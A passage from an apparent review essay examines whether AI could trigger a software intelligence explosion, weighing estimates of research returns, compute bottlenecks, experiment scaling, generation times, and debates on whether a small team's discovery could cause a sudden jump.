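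Both upward adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate as much as the data do. The computer vision figure is the best of the data, but it measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the computing power needed to run one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reach a similar view of the evidence in their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put a lot of probability above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill regard the available measures of research effort and progress as very imperfect.

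For comparison, Davidson earlier estimated *r* at about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both figures may be too high. Hardware research has therefore probably had higher returns to effort than software research, but factories would still slow a hardware feedback loop.

AI progress could be fast even with *r* below 1. Suppose that by the time AI can do all AI research, the large new AI workforce has cut the first doubling time to one month. In Eth and Davidson's example with *r* = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With *r* = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eventually *r* must fall to zero, because software can improve only so far on a fixed set of chips, but there is no particular reason to expect that limit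 to be just above human ability.

### When AI can do only part of the research

In Jones's equation, researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

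Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. AI can improve in capability, which here means only the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks. Getting better at a task it can already do counts as a gain in efficiency, because in Tadepalli's model one excellent piece of work is equal to several adequate ones on the same task.

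Each kind of progress fails without the other. If efficiency rises but capability does not, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks while people remain the only ones who can do the rest. With *α* (alpha) for the share of tasks AI can do, research output can never exceed

(output of the human staff alone) × (1 / (1 − *α*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli's main value for it is 0.61. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half the tasks, then even an unlimited supply of AI labour gives no more output than about 5,900 humans would produce. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to the output of about 370,000.

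If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. If its chips supply the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, total output can't exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks the AI can do. Efficiency gains add research labour, as population growth did in Jones's account of human history.

A software explosion therefore requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the *r* of the earlier equation, applied to the cost of running models. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

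Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency on fixed tasks by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 92% a year (2.5-fold) and staff at about 86% (2.4-fold), which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Estimating capability returns took more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli started with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth to software. He then used the human completion times of METR's test tasks to estimate how working time is divided between short and long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the length AI can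 handle automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

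The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produce an explosion when the inputs cover the range of published evidence, and different inputs would change it. Tadepalli cautions that it is not the probability of an explosion.

Efficiency seems more likely than capability to be the bottleneck. It has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and it alone prevents an explosion in 37% of them, compared with 7% for capability alone. This is because the length of tasks AI can do has grown very quickly, while the cost of a given task has fallen only about as fast as laboratories have added staff.

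Both inputs are uncertain, for different reasons. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Using that estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.36. The lowest estimate, which counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, would put them at about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

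The weak point of the capability figure is the distribution of task lengths, which comes from 96 tasks. Only 15 of them take people more than four hours, and METR chose the tasks to test AI systems rather than to represent a laboratory's work. Real research may contain far more projects that last for months. Even Tadepalli's lowest value for this input would leave capability returns at about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged, so efficiency would still be the tighter constraint. But this conclusion depends on task length being a good guide to what AI can do. If AI remains unable to do some short tasks, such as choosing which idea to pursue, the human ceiling will rise more slowly than the calculation implies.

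When *r* is this close to 1, it also matters less whether it is above or below 1. If *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take about eight months at an *r* of 1.07 and about 13 months at 0.93. Although progress would speed up in the first case and slow down in the second, a government or a safety team would have little time to respond in either. The timetable depends more on the starting speed, which depends on how much AI labour the laboratory has, than on which side of 1 *r* falls.

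Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop leads in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether it is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, because the next point requires roughly that much more research. From the speedups that AI engineers report, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they found signs that it was rising.

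The two results are compatible. While AI supplies only a small part of all research labour, doubling that part adds little to the total, so a loop can be too weak to sustain itself now and still become self-sustaining later. Cunningham and colleagues describe their figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions covers a laboratory in which AI does everything, because people always do some of the tasks in the model. With full automation, the limit set by human work would disappear, and the efficiency condition would determine the outcome. The model also omits the compute that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of compute could stop the loop even if both returns were high.

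### More labour or more intelligence?

When AI systems are the researchers in Jones's equation, *A* measures how many of them a fixed set of chips can run. As *A* grows, the chips can run more researchers, but each is only as intelligent as the earlier ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion", in contrast to Good's idea of machines that become more intelligent.

Ord suggests treating the labour model as roughly a lower limit, because an AI workforce could spend some of its time making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making them cheaper. This argument is reasonable if the model describes labour correctly. The model could be wrong if AI labour reaches Tadepalli's ceiling, where extra copies add little because none of them can do the remaining tasks.

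Eth and Davidson try to account for gains in intelligence by converting them into labour. They count software as having doubled when a new ability adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as doubling the number of copies would. This works for abilities that save time, but not for one that makes a previously impossible discovery possible, because no number of the older copies would be equivalent. Tadepalli acknowledges a related gap. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, his model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

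Modelling intelligence directly is harder because it has no agreed unit. Chess programs, for example, have gained points on the standard Elo rating scale at a roughly steady pace, so their progress is roughly linear in Elo. The same progress is exponential when measured in odds, because every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Whether the returns to intelligence are rising or falling can therefore depend on which scale a researcher picks. Ord notes that if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, so that result holds on both scales.

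METR's task length could in principle rise without limit while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. It is similar to measuring how long an AI works, on average, before making a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes, that figure becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen to 100%.

Progress might also be limited to some kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad skills that most other work requires. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, and many improvements to algorithms are easy to check. A feedback loop could therefore make AI far better at writing efficient code without making it much better at running a company or a biology laboratory. Such an explosion in efficiency would fall well short of what Good described.

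Uneven abilities could also produce false alarms. In a training process with two steps that each use half the compute, AI might be able to improve only the second. If it cut that step's compute by a factor of 100, the total would fall to 50.5% of the original. Efficiency would almost double, perhaps within weeks, and then hardly change until somebody improved the first step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Anybody who calculated *r* from the latest figures during one would find it far above 1.

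## Can that feedback loop run without more chips and more time?

A software intelligence explosion requires algorithms to keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. So far, algorithms and chips have improved together, which makes it hard to tell what better algorithms would have achieved alone.

### How much of past progress came from algorithms?

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text, their size, their amount of training data and their release date. If a newer model matched an older one with less compute, they counted the saving as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

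Between 2014 and 2023, this would add up to a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about 14 doublings. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, or about 20 doublings. By another calculation, which averaged how much each factor reduced the models' errors, larger training runs accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a trend, and no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The estimate also treats each discovery as equally useful at every scale, which Ho and colleagues doubted. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later accepted that estimates of this kind wrongly assume all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Correcting that might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. His current best guess, which includes post-training,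 is still about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

Several other estimates also give halving times of six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement means little because some of the estimates are for the cost of training models and others are for the cost of running them.

### Discoveries that need large computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual discoveries behind the 22,000-fold gain. They undid one improvement at a time in a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. For most improvements, the increase was less than twofold. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network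 that the Transformer replaced. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test raised the total gain to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

Much of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extended the curves to the scale of 2017 training runs, the LSTM needed about 77 times as much. At the scale of 2023, they estimated 352 times as much, even compared with an early version of the Transformer.

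The gap widens because the two networks' errors fall at different rates as compute *C* grows. If the old method's error is proportional to *C*^−*p* and the new method's to *C*^−*q*, the new method's efficiency gain is

gain = *k* · *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

where *k* is a constant. If *p* equals *q*, the gain is the same at every scale. If *q* is larger, the gain grows with every increase in compute, without any further discovery.

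They found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, but it favoured model size too heavily. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule corrected this in 2022, which gave a further factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the first scale-dependent gain gives a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

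When a discovery helps only at large scale, the gain is therefore partly a hardware gain. A developer using the Transformer with very little compute would have gained less than a factor of ten, while one using the LSTM with the compute of 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more to match what Transformers achieved. Most of the benefit required both the Transformer and large amounts of compute. Between 2017 and 2023, the basic design stayed the same while training runs grew enormously, so the gains in those years came mainly from hardware, although the Transformer had made them possible.

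The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. If a developer trains the same kind of model every year with more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow at all.

These results rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and a small error in either slope would greatly change the 352. A 6.5-fold gap with the earlier estimate also remains, and part of it may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data is the main source of measured progress.

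Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale. They compared the gain from newer models (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) with the gain from newer data (a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens to a much larger, better filtered one from 2025). The newer data helped more. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change in design, and a small experiment will understate the benefit of any method that helps mainly at large scale.

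Better data may also depend on compute. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute that trained the teacher. But automated researchers might write better training exercises without new chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

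Scale-dependent gains also affect the estimates of *r*, which divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If larger training runs produced much of the efficiency gain, those estimates attribute to research some gains that came from chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold (4.3 doublings) at a fixed scale of 10¹⁶ calculations, compared with 11.7 doublings at the scale of 2023. For the same research effort, *r* would be nearly two-thirds lower at the small scale.

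A laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing today would still have far more than 10¹⁶ calculations for each training run. If it found a new design with a steeper slope, it would immediately get the whole gain at its current scale. The hard part would be finding the design. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Anson Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

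### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. When *σ* is 0, two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion. For example, a taxi company with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver if all the drivers work at the same time. Replacement is easier when *σ* is higher, as on a fruit farm that can hire more pickers when it is short of harvesting machines.

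Tadepalli applied *σ* to different research tasks. Here the two inputs are research labour *L* and experimental compute *K*. The usual formula for the research effort they produce together, with equal weights, is

*F* = (½*K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

If *σ* is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of *K* · *L*. The table shows how much research effort grows when AI multiplies labour and experimental compute stays fixed:

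| Labour multiplied by | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, adding labour can speed up progress only to a limit. Tom Davidson discusses the case of 0.83 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into about 12 days. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow a very large speedup.

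The value of *σ* also changes the condition for an explosion. When *σ* is above 1, the condition is the usual *r* greater than 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending must be greater than 1. When *σ* is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as research advances. In that case, a human team of fixed size would also make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

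Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. A laboratory that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. With *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of compute,

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

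so *σ* is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu then repeated their estimate, replacing a laboratory's raw compute with the number of such experiments it could run. This time *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is meaningless in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the example of the cars and drivers.

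An invented example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a laboratory responds by using four times as much compute per employee. It has moved strongly towards the cheaper input, so *σ* is 2. Suppose its largest training run has also grown tenfold. Relative to wages, an experiment of that size costs five times as much as before, and the laboratory can run only 0.4 times as many per employee. The number of experiments fell by much less than their price rose, which suggests that the laboratory couldn't easily do without them. Measured by experiments rather than compute, *σ* is about 0.57.

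The calculation with raw compute has better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did so completely. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

The calculation with large experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate of *σ* would be affected, though a constant error would not matter.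 Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run, which this calculation needs to measure. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

The middle case, *σ* = 1, is also unfavourable to an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories. That leaves one-third for labour, which reduces *r* to a third of its previous value, from about 0.96 to 0.32 on their growth figures for OpenAI.

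These calculations hold the number of experiments fixed, but better software can increase it. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models, and can also run more AI researchers. If both inputs double whenever efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, whatever *σ* is, and the condition is again *r* greater than 1. This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If useful experiments need as much compute as the largest training runs, more efficient software doesn't increase their number.

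### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

If researchers can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model, but a constant factor of a thousand doesn't change their conclusion. It would change only if the factor kept growing, which would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

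The history of language models supports both sides. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope using models that are tiny by current standards, which suggests that researchers can spot scale-dependent discoveries with little compute if they test several sizes. But the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small, and it was not corrected for two years. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

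AI researchers might also need less compute if they think harder before running experiments. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that uses part of its budget to plan which research directions to test. On six tasks, it matched or beat a system called AutoResearch with 29% fewer attempts (112 compared with 158). This is direct evidence that planning can replace some experiments. But the tasks were small, and an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of experiments would need reductions like this repeatedly.

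Ho and Whitfill argue that statistics on past research can add little more and that answering the question requires dedicated experiments. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that tests at the largest scale need as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

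Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, using AI agents in place of some of the staff to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' guesses would be rough, but they would be about current research and not depend on estimates of past prices.

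### The time each round takes

Experiments take time as well as compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's growth equation puts no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

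The growth equation also treats every improvement as feeding back immediately. A real laboratory has to design a system, train it and test it before the system can help to build its successor. The time for one full round of this loop is the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord replaces continuous growth with separate rounds, where round *n* takes a time *T*ₙ and adds an amount Δ*A*ₙ to capability. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

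- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds can take place before that date.
- The sum Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof is that capability is still finite on a given date if only finitely many rounds fit before it and each adds a finite amount. If infinitely many rounds fit and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every finite level before that date.

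Infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If round *n* takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the length of a round approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit. Rounds that keep halving in length, as in Solomonoff's model of ever faster computers, do fit into a finite time.

If rounds of self-improvement shorten too slowly, larger gains per round cannot make capability reach infinity in a finite time. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes a time proportional to 1/*n* and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, where *A* is the capability already reached. Capability grows extremely fast but remains finite at every date. In another example, round *n* takes a time proportional to 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to capability. If the first round takes a month, capability reaches infinity after about eight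 and a half years.

No real generation time can fall to zero, because training and testing always take some time. Suppose that capability doubles in every round, and that the first round takes 24 months, the next 12 and the next 6. Halving the time forever would produce infinite capability at month 48. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months:

| Month | Capability if rounds keep halving | Capability if no round is shorter than 3 months |
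|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

The two paths are identical until month 45. After that, the path with the three-month minimum doubles every three months and does not become infinite at month 48. A curve fitted to the first 45 months would still seem to give strong evidence that it does.

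While the rounds are getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential. Once they reach their minimum length, growth is exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, but it can still be faster if that factor keeps rising. For example, if three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, the total gain after a year is 1,024-fold. If this pattern continues, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each round still takes three months, so capability remains finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times alone therefore don't show that capability would become infinite in a finite time.

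The minimum time needed differs greatly between kinds of improvement. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print the finest features on chips takes decades, a better pre-training method takes months, and an agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds. The fastest loop probably runs out of improvements soon if the model never changes. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could use more efficient algorithms to shorten its training runs, but that would leave less of the efficiency gain for making the next model more capable.

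Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would keep multiplying capability by about the same factor. In that case, growth might start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth might settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as improvements run out. Even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

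## Could one new method from a small team cause a jump?

A feedback loop needs many rounds of improvement, and each round takes compute and time. A single large enough discovery could avoid both limits. In this scenario, a few researchers, without needing help from AI, find a method so much better than today's that a modest computer can run a superintelligence.

### A few deep insights, or a lot of content?

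Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and a later book collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence might depend on a small number of deep insights. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful when somebody adds the last gear. He considered recursive self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but not the only one. Human intelligence was a break with the past even though no human had redesigned their own brain.

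Yudkowsky used chess to show what an insight can do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through huge numbers of possible moves, while Kasparov relied on patterns he had learned. A search program usually needs exponentially more computing power to keep rising in the rankings, but people seem to rise steadily as they study. A method that found such patterns in every field would get far more ability from each unit of compute. Without one, Yudkowsky thought, extra hardware would achieve little, and he wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

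Hanson admired Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat's team had been entering by hand since 1984. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", he endorsed Lenat's conclusion that AI researchers overrate architecture, the overall design of a system, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If a mind is a large collection of facts and tools, no single missing piece is worth very much, so a team with a new idea gets only a small lead. In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson added that a theory of great leaps should first be tested on ordinary insights, because there are many of them.

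By 2013, Yudkowsky was describing the issue as an open question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself.

Language models fit neither position well. The Transformer's design is simple, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but a Transformer is useful only after training on a vast amount of human writing, and that writing resembles Hanson's accumulated content. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

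### Byrnes's small-team scenario

Yudkowsky expected a small group to build real AI. Large companies built the leading language models, and Paul Christiano has cited that expectation as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, still expects a small group to build real AI, and explains why in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.

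Byrnes thinks that language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, contains about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes they run one general learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain must also fit into the genome, which is fairly small. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, without modification. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

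He guesses that a system using this algorithm could match a person, at human speed, on roughly one gaming graphics card. He thinks it might even train from scratch on that card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. For GPT-4, a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² calculations, which ten H100 chips running at their theoretical peak could do in 12 days. His estimate depends on contested opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in the essay.

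Byrnes also estimates that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the new method seems irrelevant to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to cover the same range.

Language models were useful long before they were better than people, because they learn useful skills quickly by imitating human text. The new kind of system would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superintelligence, such as an inability to learn language, would also stop the system from impressing people who already have language models, so few obstacles would remain by the time it impressed them.

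Anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must therefore name a bottleneck that allows impressive work but takes hundreds of person-years to remove. Byrnes cannot think of one. He adds that if developers got stuck, they could look for the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Nick Bostrom's formula from 2014 shows why this takeoff needs no feedback loop:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

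Recursive self-improvement increases optimisation power, the effort and skill that go into improving the system. Byrnes instead expects a discovery to reduce recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. A thousandfold reduction would speed up progress as much as a thousandfold increase in research effort. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, his upper limit for the takeoff. At his lower limit, a single training run would produce both the first impressive system and a superintelligence.

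AI could start to help with the research near the end, but Byrnes thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put great weight on AI becoming much better than people at AI research. Byrnes replies that an AI with that ability would already be far better than people at everything else.

He also expects the takeoff to be local. A team that needs little hardware doesn't have to fund it by selling early versions of its system, so the system could become superintelligent before anyone outside the team has used it.

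### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of research to reach their current level.

Byrnes answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of this work did not go into the core. He estimates that since 2018, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have made training only about ten times as efficient, apart from the Transformer and the correction to the balance of model size and data. One of his examples is nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, at about a 600th of the training cost. Byrnes's rough breakdown of the saving is:

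| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The low figure for learning algorithms agrees with the small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. But the work on data and engineering also took years, and a new method might need similar work of its own. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would not depend on such data, and that cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly. Both replies depend on his description of the new method being correct.

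Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He argues that a person who automatically repeated what others say in the same situation would understand less, because they would no longer stop to ask what it meant. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that this comparison describes something very different from a discovery in a basement, because language models would do a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, and the new method would use enormous computers.

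Another commenter argued that evolution can only build a brain through small steps that are each useful, so partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. But engineers may copy the parts in a different order, so their partial copies need not be useful. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

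Compute is the harder problem for Byrnes's argument. Greenblatt expects the first working version of the method to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If so, a company with a huge data centre could use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

Greenblatt used Go to estimate the gap between skilled human and strongly superhuman performance, placing a skilled player two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above. He estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to cross that gap. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations near the level of top humans. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take about 40,000 times more compute.

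Even a 40,000-fold increase could be fast. If the method first worked on ten H100s, the increase would require about 400,000 of them, roughly a quarter of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. If it first worked only on the world's largest data centre, the increase would take almost nine years at the recent growth rate of such sites. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much hardware the method needs when it first works.

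The history of language models suggests that a new method would need a lot of compute to cause a jump. Because the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, a small team might not have noticed how good it was. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, is a partial exception. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. But one chip would still need about 320 years for that run, and DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale. Byrnes replies that compute would relate differently to performance in a very different algorithm. That is possible, but then the history of machine learning doesn't support his hardware estimate.

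Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that large laboratories would adopt a new method only when language models stopped improving, and that progress would then continue at about the same rate. This is plausible if the method is about as good as language models when the laboratories adopt it. If it is much better by then, the existing data centres would be a hardware overhang that makes the jump larger.

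Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with less hardware than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone else had built powerful AI. He was less sceptical of sudden discoveries in general, and gave about a 10% chance that one would cause a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can do all AI research. He gave about a 20% chance of such a jump at any time before extremely capable superintelligence.

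### How often has technology jumped?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events caused a clear jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

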